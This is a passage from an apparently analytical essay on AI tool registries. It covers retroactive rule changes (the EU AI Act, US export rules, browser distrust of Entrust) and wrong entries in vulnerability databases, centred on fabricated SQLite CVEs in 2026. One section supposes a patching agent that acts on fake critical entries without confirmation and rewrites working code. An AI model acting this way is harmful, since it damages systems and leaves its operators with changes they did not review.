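A stored list is enough for most short outages, but it eventually gets too old to trust. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier $5,000 for equipment it ordered, but the company's gateway has an expired list and cannot reach the registry. Delaying the payment would cost the company about $20, while paying a fraudulent supplier would cost it the full $5,000. By the formula used earlier for unlisted tools, the gateway should hold the payment if the chance of fraud is above 20/5,020, or about 0.4%.

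In an ordinary outage the chance is probably much lower than that, because few approved suppliers become fraudulent in an afternoon. But a fraudster whose account is about to be blocked has a reason to cause an outage, just as an attacker with a stolen key has a reason to block a browser's check. If even one in a hundred payments attempted during outages were part of such a fraud, the gateway should hold them all. So failing closed seems right for large payments that are hard to reverse, with a person available to release urgent ones.

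Failing closed halfway through a payment can itself cause harm. If the gateway cuts the agent off after the bank has sent the money but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay again when the connection returns. The gateway should check every tool the payment needs before any money moves, then let the agent record, confirm or cancel the payment even if the registry goes offline. The agent should also attach a unique reference number to the payment so that the bank can recognise a second attempt.

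The same agent may also look up the equipment's delivery date. An error there would do very little harm, so the gateway could reasonably use a list that is several days old. A company can set the list's maximum age separately for each kind of action, for instance one hour for a $5,000 payment and a week for looking up a delivery date.

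## Rule changes that affect systems already deployed

A gateway can start blocking tools within minutes of receiving a new version of a list. But the company using the gateway may have built an agent around one of those tools, and the agent may have used it thousands of times while the list allowed it. The list's maintainer therefore has to decide to what extent a change applies retroactively, as well as how quickly it reaches gateways.

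### Three kinds of change

Suppose a company deploys an agent on 1 March to vet new suppliers. The agent uses a tool that looks up a firm's address and owners, and the registry permits that tool. On 15 June the maintainer bans it. Depending on its wording, the ban could do one of three things:

- govern only agents that companies deploy after 15 June, so that the March agent can keep using the tool
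- stop the March agent from using the tool from 15 June, but leave its earlier lookups alone
- treat the earlier lookups as violations too, although the registry permitted them at the time.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected to retroactive rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described law as a way of guiding conduct by rules, and people cannot follow a rule that does not yet exist. He did accept retroactive laws that repair an earlier failure. In his example, a state voids marriages that lack an official stamp, then fails to supply the stamps. A later law that validates those marriages is retroactive, but it helps people who could not have obeyed the first one. Likewise, a registry maintainer who bans a tool by mistake could retroactively clear everyone who used it during the ban.

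American courts have turned a similar objection into a presumption that new laws do not apply retroactively. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work in the 1980s, when federal civil rights law did not allow damages for it. Congress changed the law in 1991, while her appeal was pending, but the Court refused to apply the new damages to the old conduct. A law is retroactive in this sense if it attaches new legal consequences to past events, for example by increasing liability for them. The Court based the presumption on fairness, because people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. According to the encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, Congress can usually override the presumption by making its intention clear.

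Government agencies have less freedom. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency cannot make backdated rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. The case concerned Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A court had struck down a 1981 rule on payments to hospitals because the government skipped the required public consultation. In 1984 the government reissued the rule, backdated it to July 1981 and took back more than $2 million from seven hospitals.

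In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished backdated rules from rules with "secondary" retroactivity, which change only the future consequences of something already done. His example was a rule that taxes the future income of trusts, including those set up before the rule existed. Agencies may generally make such rules, but a court can strike one down as arbitrary if someone made a large investment in reliance on the old rule and the new one makes it worthless. Scalia doubted that agencies need backdated rules at all. *Retroactivity and Administrative Rulemaking* suggests that he thought them rare largely because the government's brief gave few examples.

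These decisions restrain public bodies in the United States, but a private maintainer can put almost any rule about past conduct into its terms. For example, the terms could let it close a publisher's account over a tool that broke no rule when it was released. Users of a private registry have little protection against this unless they negotiate for it.

### The March agent after the June ban

The agent's future calls are the simplest part. If the ban covers existing systems, the gateway refuses every lookup once it has the new list. The company loses what it spent on connecting the tool and has to find a replacement. Scalia had this kind of loss in mind, though it would rarely be big enough for a court to be concerned about it.

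Bans are harder to apply to half-finished tasks. An agent may have checked 600 of 1,000 suppliers for a quarterly review when the maintainer bans a tool it is using. If the tool's owner failed to renew some paperwork, the agent could reasonably finish the other 400, but if the tool copies passwords, the agent should stop at once, mark the review as incomplete and alert somebody. The maintainer could specify in the registry entry how to handle unfinished tasks, for instance by letting those that began before the ban run for another 24 hours. But a gateway receives individual calls rather than whole tasks, so it would have to rely on the agent for the start time, and a badly built agent could report that every call belongs to an old task.

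The agent has also stored the tool's results. At 1,000 lookups a day, it has 106,000 of them by the time of the ban, and how many are suspect depends on the reason for the ban. If the tool's owner has come under sanctions, the stored addresses are as accurate as before. If the tool began to return false owners after an update on 20 May, the company should recheck the 26,000 results since then, at five cents each, or $1,300 in total. If the owner obtained its data illegally from the start, the company may have to delete all 106,000. A ban entry should therefore give the reason and, where the maintainer knows it, the date the problem began. Without that date, a careful company would recheck every result, which would cost $5,300.

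Other systems may depend on those results. For example, a second team may have used them to train a model that predicts which suppliers will go bankrupt. The company can easily correct a wrong address in a database, but removing the influence of 26,000 false records from a trained model usually means retraining it. The company can only do that if it kept a record of where each item came from.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete AI models they had already built. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. But the Commission alleged that Everalbum had deceived those users, which was already illegal, so the order did not apply a later rule to earlier conduct.

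Under the *Landgraf* presumption, a new law would not normally make the April calls unlawful, and the company can use its gateway's log to show that the list permitted the tool on the day. But a tool's place on an allowlist is not a general defence. If the company knew in April that the tool leaked data and used it anyway, it may have been negligent under the law at the time, and a customer could sue over that without relying on the June ban.

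Legislatures occasionally impose liability for acts that were lawful at the time. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up waste they dumped before it passed, and courts have upheld this. The main justification is that somebody has to pay for the cleanup, and the polluter has a weaker claim to avoid the bill than the taxpayer does. This seems a poor model for registries, because a company that checked the list and followed it did what the maintainer wanted, and making it pay anyway gives it less reason to check next time.

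### Older systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU treats older AI systems differently depending on the rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, settled the postponement that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The table gives the current main dates.

| Rule | Start for new systems | Treatment of older systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Same date |
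| Two bans added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Same date |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |

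The two new bans cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The exemptions for older systems in Article 111 do not apply to any of the bans. An image generator from 2024 therefore had to comply with the new bans from 2 December 2026, just as a newly released one did.

Older systems got four more months to comply with the duty to mark content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dividing line as 2 August 2026. A provider that launched a video generator on 1 August had until December to comply, but a competitor that launched one a day later had to comply immediately. The four months were a compromise. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission and the Council had wanted six months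 and Parliament three.

The exemption for older high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, is far more generous. It has no end date for private users, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It also covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Providers therefore have a strong reason to launch a system by 1 December 2027, even if they have few customers for it yet.

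The postponement increased the number of exempt systems. The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems launched before 2 August 2026, but the amended text ties the exemption to the new starting dates. Under the old timetable, a recruitment system launched in 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but now it need not comply until its design changes significantly.

The AI Act's original recitals equate a "significant change" with a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale), and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. This definition is awkward to apply to older systems, because many of them never had a conformity assessment. For them, the question is mostly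 whether a change affects compliance with a requirement such as accuracy, security or human oversight, or gives the system a new purpose.

Turning a tool that sorts applications into one that monitors employees would plainly end the exemption, while correcting a spelling mistake in a menu plainly would not. Replacing the underlying language model is a less clear case, but it may well end the exemption because it could easily affect accuracy. Suppose an agent that sorts job applications has been on the market since March 2027. If a registry bans one of its tools in June 2028 and the replacement makes the agent less accurate, the provider may lose the exemption and have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

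The test rewards providers for leaving old systems as they are. This may not matter much for software that changes every few weeks, since it will probably lose the exemption soon, but it gives providers of stable products a reason to put off improvements. The US Clean Air Act similarly encouraged owners to keep old, dirty power plants running, because it set strict standards for new plants and exempted many existing ones until their owners made major changes.

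Lawmakers also had to decide how to set the start date for the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wanted them to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may be late again. Delayed standards were one of the main reasons for moving the first deadline.

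### The export rule of September 2025

The Entity List, kept by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names foreign companies and others to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. An entry previously did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. In September 2025 the US government extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, which brought in many companies that the list does not name (Federal Register, 2025). The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, already treated companies owned by sanctioned parties in much the same way.

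The rule adds together the shares that different listed companies own. In its example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%, so the restrictions cover Company C. They also cover Company D, because Company C owns half of it. The Bureau wanted to stop listed companies from setting up new subsidiaries faster than officials could list them. But an exporter could no longer rely on the government's combined screening list, and could be liable for a shipment even without knowing who owned the buyer.

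The rule took effect on 29 September, one day before its official publication. It included two provisions for business in progress. Goods already on a carrier to a port could still be exported if the export was complete by 29 October. A temporary licence also allowed some trade with newly covered companies, mainly in friendly countries or in joint ventures with partners from the United States or those countries. The rule gave the licence's expiry date as 28 November in one place and 1 December in another.

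The press releases were even more confusing. In one version, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the restrictions would generally take effect 60 days after publication. In another, it said they were effective immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). An exporter who relied on the first version could have broken the rule for weeks.

The Treasury Secretary announced the rule's suspension in a television interview on 30 October, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had published anything, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025). The Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for 42 days, and provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. The suspension did not apply retroactively, so an exporter who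 had shipped to a half-owned subsidiary without a licence in October could in principle still face a penalty.

The Bureau estimated that the suspension would lead to 245 fewer licence applications. At its figure of 29.7 minutes per application, that would save about 121 hours of work across the whole economy. The estimate leaves out most of the burden, which is finding out who owns each foreign customer. An exporter with 2,000 foreign customers that spent half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours.

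The rule's suspension was due to end on Monday 9 November 2026. On Thursday 5 November, the government filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies by two months.

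Exporters must now either prepare for a rule that may never return or risk being unprepared if it returns in January. The Bureau introduced the rule because of a security danger, but when it applies now depends on trade talks. Users of an AI registry could face the same uncertainty if governments started to bargain over its entries.

### Distrust from a stated date

Browser makers phased out a supplier much more smoothly in 2024. In June, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new website certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority. Google said Entrust had failed for years to follow industry rules and deliver promised improvements. Chrome would still accept certificates issued before a cut-off date, which Google first set at 31 October and later moved to 11 November. Mozilla set the cut-off for Firefox at the end of November.

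Website owners with Entrust certificates had more than four months' notice and did not have to do anything on the cut-off date itself. They could switch to another authority when their certificates came up for renewal. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so the last ones Chrome accepted would expire by mid-December 2025.

This method needs a date that the supplier cannot forge. In 2016 Mozilla found that another authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates to get around a deadline. Chrome therefore judged Entrust's certificates by when a public log first recorded them, rather than by the issue date Entrust wrote on them. An exemption for older AI systems is open to the same abuse if nobody verifies the deployment dates that companies report.

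A tool registry could copy the method by accepting versions it recorded before 15 June and refusing later ones. That would make sense if the maintainer no longer trusted the tool's owner to behave well in future, but it wouldn't help if the existing versions were already stealing data. The browser makers could wait because their complaint was about Entrust's reliability, and they had no reason to think that most of its existing certificates were fraudulent.

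### What each remedy costs

These cases use four ways of softening a change, often in combination. A notice period delays the rule for everyone. Grandfathering exempts what existed before the rule, and a sunset date ends that exemption. A wind-down permit lets people finish particular business after the rule takes effect.

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Harm continues until the rule starts, and some people rush to act before it does | Anyone who needs time to switch | Over four months for Entrust's customers |
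| Grandfathering | Older systems may stay below the new standard for years, and newcomers bear costs that established rivals avoid | Owners of existing systems | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
| Wind-down permit | Somebody has to decide which business qualifies and check that it does | People with contracts or tasks in progress | Goods in transit under the export rule |
| Sunset date | Harm continues until the date, and owners lobby to extend it | Existing users for a time, then the public | Marking by older generative systems |

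Grandfathering is politically the easiest option because it benefits existing companies, which can lobby, and disadvantages newcomers that may not exist yet. It also protects owners who never relied on the old rule. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 knows that the new rule takes effect in December, but it gets the same exemption as one that launched in 2023. A fairer exemption would cover only systems launched before the new rule was announced.

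Wind-down permits are more precise than exemptions based on deployment date, which makes them harder to administer. A permit to finish the quarterly review would allow the March agent 400 more calls. An exemption for all agents deployed before June would let it make 1,000 calls a day, or 365,000 a year, for as long as the company kept it running.

Sunset dates seem like a good compromise, but only if people believe the government will keep to them. Once it has postponed a deadline, companies may reasonably wait to see whether it will do so again, and those that prepared on time have paid for work that their competitors put off.

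### Acute danger and reliance on the old rule

The case for immediate effect is strongest when a tool is already doing serious harm. A notice period lets that harm continue, often to people who had no part in choosing the tool, such as customers whose data it leaks. Advance notice can also make matters worse, because an attacker who knows when a tool will stop working will try to get everything out of it before then.

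Suppose 500 companies use the lookup tool. A sudden ban would cost each of them $20,000 in emergency work, and 30 days' notice would reduce that to $5,000. Notice would then save $7.5 million in total, or $250,000 for each day of delay. If the tool would cause $10 million of harm a day if malicious, the maintainer should give notice when the chance of that is below 2.5% and ban the tool at once when it is higher. A maintainer can rarely estimate the chance so exactly, but it can usually tell whether it is dealing with a missed paperwork deadline or credible evidence of theft.

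Companies that relied on the old rule can answer that they did what the maintainer asked and spent money on a tool the list permitted. If permission can disappear overnight, the list becomes much less predictable, and companies will invest less in permitted tools or pay to keep a spare one ready. Because a maintainer bears almost none of the cost of a sudden ban, it may also call too many things emergencies.

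This is a good reason to limit emergency bans, but a weak reason to keep a dangerous tool in use. A maintainer could, for example, let an emergency ban expire after 14 days unless it publishes its evidence and confirms the ban. Companies can also reduce their own losses by keeping a second lookup tool ready, which may cut the time they need to switch from a week to an hour.

The argument from danger justifies stopping the agent's calls from 15 June onward, and perhaps warning companies about the results they have stored. It does not justify penalties for the calls in April, because a penalty cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

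### Models that people have already downloaded

All of these remedies depend on being able to apply the new rule to the older system. This is usually possible when a model runs on its provider's own servers, because the provider can add a filter overnight that applies from each user's next request. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Small models run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone install it.

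The EU's new ban on intimate images takes some account of this. The regulation's recitals suggest that providers which keep effective control over a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. The recitals specifically mention open-source releases. A person who uses a downloaded model to make the banned images also breaks the law. But nothing checks a list before the model runs, so the authorities can only find out afterwards, perhaps when the images appear online.

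A new rule can affect a downloaded model only where an enforcement point stands between the model and the outside world. If the March agent runs on downloaded weights but reaches the lookup tool through the company's gateway, the June ban works as well as it would for a hosted model. A bank can also refuse a payment that the agent requests, and a website can deny it access. Each of these measures blocks the forbidden action without changing the model.

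Computing hardware is another place to enforce rules, because the largest models need far more of it than most people own. The US government already controls some access to data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. It applies based on who uses the chips rather than which model they run. A government could in principle require data centres to check models against a registry as well, though this would not affect small models run on laptops.

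The type of tool matters as much as the type of model. The lookup tool in the example runs on its owner's server, so the owner can shut it down and the gateway can block the connection. If the company had downloaded the tool and its data in March, an agent on the same machine could keep using them without going through a gateway. This might violate policy or even the law after the June ban, but it would be up to the company to delete the files.

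## Wrong entries and how they are corrected

Maintainers change some entries because a policy has changed, and others because the entries were wrong from the start. Vulnerability databases are useful for studying wrong entries because much of their history is public and many other systems copy from them automatically.

### From a report to a scanner

An entry begins when somebody reports a flaw to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to issue CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to issue a number to the CNA whose scope fits best, often the software's own maker. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs the CVE programme for CISA, serves as a CNA of last resort for products that no other CNA covers.

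A CNA should issue a number if it has "reasonable evidence" that the flaw exists and the flaw is public or soon will be. The rules do not require it to reproduce the flaw. If it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should issue the number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem. Once it makes the number public, it has 72 hours to publish a record describing the flaw.

The NVD copies each new record within about an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NVD analysts may then add a severity score, the type of error behind the flaw, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. CISA has offered a similar service since May 2024, but stopped listing affected products that December, partly because the work took so long. Scanning companies and other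 databases copy the results. A scanner compares the product list with the software on a company's machines and raises an alert when it finds a match.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. The reporter may be mistaken or lying, and an analyst may list the wrong versions or misjudge the severity. The inspector general had two specialists score each of 69 flaws, and they chose the same full set of ratings for only eight (12%). Two people can differ on one rating and still reach similar scores, so this figure probably overstates the disagreement. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score.

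### "Rejected" and "disputed"

A CVE record can be reserved, published or rejected. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes these states from the "disputed" tag, which marks a disagreement about a record and may be temporary or permanent. A disputed record stays in force, with an explanation of the disagreement. A CNA can reject a published record if, for example, it finds that no flaw exists or that the record duplicates another, and it must explain why.

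JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes a dispute over "ip", a popular package that checks whether a network address is private or public. A researcher obtained a CVE entry for a bug in the package, and the entry was published with a critical severity rating. The package's maintainer thought the security impact "rather dubious", because programs would rarely pass the package an address an attacker had chosen. Other developers replied with cases in which the bug could do real harm. The maintainer eventually archived the project.

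Whether that bug is dangerous depends on how each program uses the package, so tagging the entry as disputed seems fairer than removing it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a debate about entries that stay disputed permanently. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives make a final decision, while others preferred to show users both views. An automated system will probably read only the score and ignore the two views that a person could weigh.

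CNAs rarely withdraw entries after publication. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 40,480 records numbered for 2025. CNAs had withdrawn 103 of them after publication, or about one in 400, including 18 that had been disputed. Another 120 were still in dispute. The low rate could mean that most entries are sound, or that complaining is so much trouble that few people bother. runZero mentions both explanations, and its count is consistent with either.

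### The SQLite case of July 2026

SQLite is a database program built into phones, web browsers and many other products. On 27 July 2026 MITRE published several CVE records about supposed flaws in it, based on advisories from a newly created GitHub account. According to one of them, CVE-2026-51302, SQLite 3.41 kept using memory after releasing it, and a remote attacker could exploit this to steal data or run code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that MITRE reserved the number on 7 June, 50 days before publishing the record, and entered the vendor and product as "n/a".

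The records spread within hours. The software company Red Hat's tracker automatically imported CVE-2026-51302 at 16:01 UTC the same day (Red Hat, *Bug 2507543 (CVE-2026-51302)*, 2026). Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed CVE-2026-51303 as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-51303*, 2026).

The analysis that followed made the claims look more credible. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the NVD quickly flagged entries in the batch as critical and that CISA's service agreed. MITRE's record of CVE-2026-51302 had named no product in the proper field, but the NVD's data linked it to SQLite 3.41.0, which a scanner could match. Red Hat first scored it 10.0, the maximum, and later cut the score to 7.6, which is still "high". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* shows that the record also had labels indicating that attackers could automate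 the attack and that a demonstration existed, but the demonstration didn't work.

On 29 July Richard Hipp, SQLite's author, wrote on the project's forum that security analysts had begun to email him about fictitious CVE entries (Hipp 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). He said that a random sample contained no valid entries. The Linux company SUSE told him that it had checked many of the entries with Anthropic's model Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

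Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, published a detailed test, dated 30 July, of six entries. The JFrog team compared each advisory with SQLite's source code for the versions it named. They then compiled the official releases in isolated environments and ran each advisory's demonstration exactly as written, with a tool that detects memory errors. None triggered a memory error. The team also compared the product data in different databases.

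| Entry | Score | Problem with the advisory | Result of its demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Key function did not exist in that version | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Supposed fix did not exist | Invalid database command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Cited lines held unrelated code | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Key function did not exist in that version | Malformed input |
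| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cited lines were past the end of the file | Malformed input |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Function took different arguments | Ran normally |

JFrog also reviewed all 55 advisories from the same account and judged 54 to be fabricated. The other described a real bug, but with unverified details. An AI-text detector flagged the advisories as machine-written, but this is weak evidence of fabrication because detectors make mistakes and people can also use AI to write genuine reports. The missing functions and impossible line numbers are much stronger evidence.

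Coopersmith (2026) writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. On 4 August Hipp wrote that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers, and that the entries had been taken down because other people complained.

MITRE may not have broken its own rules by staying silent. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which applied at the time, exempted a CNA of last resort from notifying suppliers that, like SQLite, were not CNAs. The version that took effect on 25 August 2026 has the same exemption. Still, if MITRE had the report when it reserved the number, an email to Hipp during those 50 days would probably have exposed the fake.

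### What a patching agent would have done

If a company had an agent that read new critical entries every morning and fixed the reported flaws without asking anyone, it would have started work on SQLite on 28 July, three days before MITRE withdrew the entries.

CVE-2026-51303 would have been fairly harmless. Its advisory listed 3.51.3 as the fixed version, so the agent would probably have upgraded SQLite, run some tests and marked the flaw as fixed. The company would have wasted some time, taken a small risk that the upgrade broke something, and recorded the repair of a flaw that never existed.

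CVE-2026-51302 could have done more damage. It described a faulty interaction between two functions, but version 3.41 didn't contain one of them, and the other worked correctly. Berger warns that an agent might search for the missing function, write a patch or recommend changes based on code that does not exist. It could also "repair" the working function and introduce a real bug.

The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* calls AI agents the systems most likely to be fooled by such entries. That seems too strong, given that Claude identified many of them as fabricated when SUSE asked. Whether an agent is fooled probably depends a great deal on its task. An agent told to fix every critical entry has little reason to question one, but if it were told to confirm the flaw first, it would run the demonstration and see nothing happen. A company could require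 that confirmation before its agent changes any code, and have a person decide what to do if the flaw can't be confirmed.

### Who has to prove what

The side with the burden of proof loses if nobody produces enough evidence. In the SQLite case, a plausible description was enough to get an entry published, but removing it took detailed evidence that the flaw did not exist. Hipp complained that MITRE seemed to accept entries from anyone without validation but required a lot of it to take one down.

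The second task is also harder in itself. One reproducible crash can prove that a flaw exists, but proving that there is none may require someone to examine a great deal of code. JFrog could refute the SQLite claims quickly because they were so crude. According to The Next Web, Berger argues that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce but as much effort as ever to check.

MITRE and most other CNAs that issue entries for other people's software rely on what Coopersmith calls an "honor system". They trust whoever reports a flaw to have verified it, because they often lack the money, software or details to verify it themselves.

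There is a good case for listing reported flaws quickly and checking them later. If a flaw is real, attackers may already know about it, and users cannot protect themselves until they know too. A maker may also deny a flaw to protect its reputation, so requiring its consent would let it block the listing. JFrog argues that publishing without the maintainer's agreement puts great strain on volunteers but protects others by making risks visible.

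The cost of this policy depends on how many reports are false. Suppose a CNA receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false, and could catch the false ones by delaying every entry for two days to check it. If 10,000 organisations each waste half an hour on every false entry, at $60 an hour, the 50 false entries cost $15 million. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws (Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*), which would be about 13 of the 950 real ones. Checking first is then worthwhile if a two-day delay costs users less than about $1.1 million per exploited flaw. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were false, that threshold would rise to about $5.4 million, so the case for checking first gets stronger as false reports become more common.

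A maintainer could avoid much of this trade-off by publishing a report immediately with an "unverified" tag. Security staff could then read it, but systems would not act on it automatically. The CVE programme has no such tag. For an AI registry, the evidence required should probably depend on what an entry does. One credible report could be enough for a warning about a tool. An entry that makes thousands of gateways block the tool should need a reproduced attack or equally strong evidence, unless the block is a short emergency suspension.

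### How long a correction takes

The time to correction runs from the publication of a wrong entry until systems stop acting on it. About two days after the SQLite entries were published, Hipp complained publicly, and MITRE rejected them two days later. That was fast, probably because SQLite is famous and several companies investigated. The author of an obscure tool might wait far longer.

The rejection did not remove the entries from other databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a copy in a database of flaws in open-source software, still contained the original claim and a score of 7.5 after its last change on 1 August. In Red Hat's tracker, both entries still had the status "NEW" after changes on 4 August, and Red Hat's *Bug 2507555 (CVE-2026-51303)* (2026) was linked to five other bug reports. Averlon's *CVE-2026-51303*, a page in a security company's database, still gives that fake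 a score of 9.8.

MITRE kept the records visible, as the MCP Registry does with deleted servers, but replaced each description with a removal notice under the same number. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows the notice, which begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD" and explains that the issue was not a security problem.

A removal notice only works if downstream systems recheck old entries as well as fetching new ones, recognise the "rejected" status, and stop showing alerts based on rejected entries. The CVE Program's rules require its members to display the "disputed" label and the explanation with it, but many companies that copy the data are not members.

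Even a system that does all this may not undo what it has already done. If the patching agent changed SQLite's code on 28 July, the notice of 31 July will not change it back. The agent should therefore record which entry led to each change, so that the company can find and reverse the changes. A gateway that blocked a tool because of a wrong entry is easier to correct, because it can unblock the tool as soon as it gets the notice.

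### More entries than anyone can analyse

The false entries arrived when the databases were already overloaded. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up with submissions.

Growth then accelerated. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General projected in May 2026 that the year's total would exceed 60,000. By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222, according to Cornelißen. The site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

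Poor management made the backlog worse. NIST's contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. In May it promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. During this time, NIST and CISA duplicated each other's analysis at least 21,000 times.

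On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it defines as critical. It still lists the rest, but as "lowest priority". It moved the backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email a request for analysis.

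Setting priorities was sensible, because NIST could not analyse everything and attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. But a flaw meets the criterion of known exploitation only after somebody has been attacked.

### When "not analysed" looks like "safe"

An entry without analysis can easily look like one that needs no action. If it has no list of affected products, a scanner that relies on that list raises no alert. If it has no score, a rule such as "fix everything scored 7 or higher" may skip it as if it were a trivial flaw.

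For example, a company's software may contain 300 listed flaws, only 180 of which have usable product data. The scanner finds those 180, and the company fixes them. The next scan reports no problems even though the other 120 flaws remain, and a manager who sees only that report would conclude that the company is secure.

Missing product lists are probably a bigger problem than missing scores. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit entries included a score, and CISA supplied scores for the rest. But NIST is now the only US government source of the standardised product data that many scanners use. Companies can buy similar data from private suppliers, but those that cannot afford it have to work with incomplete data.

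An AI registry should have separate statuses for "reviewed, no problem found" and "not yet reviewed", and each enforcement point should have an explicit rule for unreviewed entries. A gateway might let agents use an unreviewed tool on test data but not on customer records. If the registry instead gives both kinds of entry an empty "warnings" field, the gateway cannot tell them apart.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

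The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General recommended that NIST write a strategic plan for the NVD, make it easier for outsiders to supply product data, coordinate with CISA and calculate fewer scores. Calculating fewer scores would by itself free about $800,000 over two years. NIST argued that submitters' scores may be biased and that independent checks have value, but it gave the inspector general no evidence of bias. The SQLite case offers limited support for either side. Someone outside MITRE scored the fake entries, but a second score based on the same false description is a weak check.

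In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, with comments due by 13 October. It asked which tasks AI could take over, which should stay under human review, and what safeguards AI-generated fixes need (TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). It also asked whether the current numbers, product names and severity scores are good enough (ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

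NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes a tool called V-etalon that uses AI to help analyse entries. NIST hopes it will eventually provide a basis for evaluating the information in those entries. Such a tool could reduce the backlog, but it would not necessarily improve accuracy. When the inspector general's team had an AI model rate flaws, its ratings were about as inconsistent as the human specialists'. If a tool added scores and product lists to a false report without testing the report's claims, it would also make the report look more credible, as happened with SQLite.

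In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, one response to NIST's request, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing the usual ways of managing flaws. They propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

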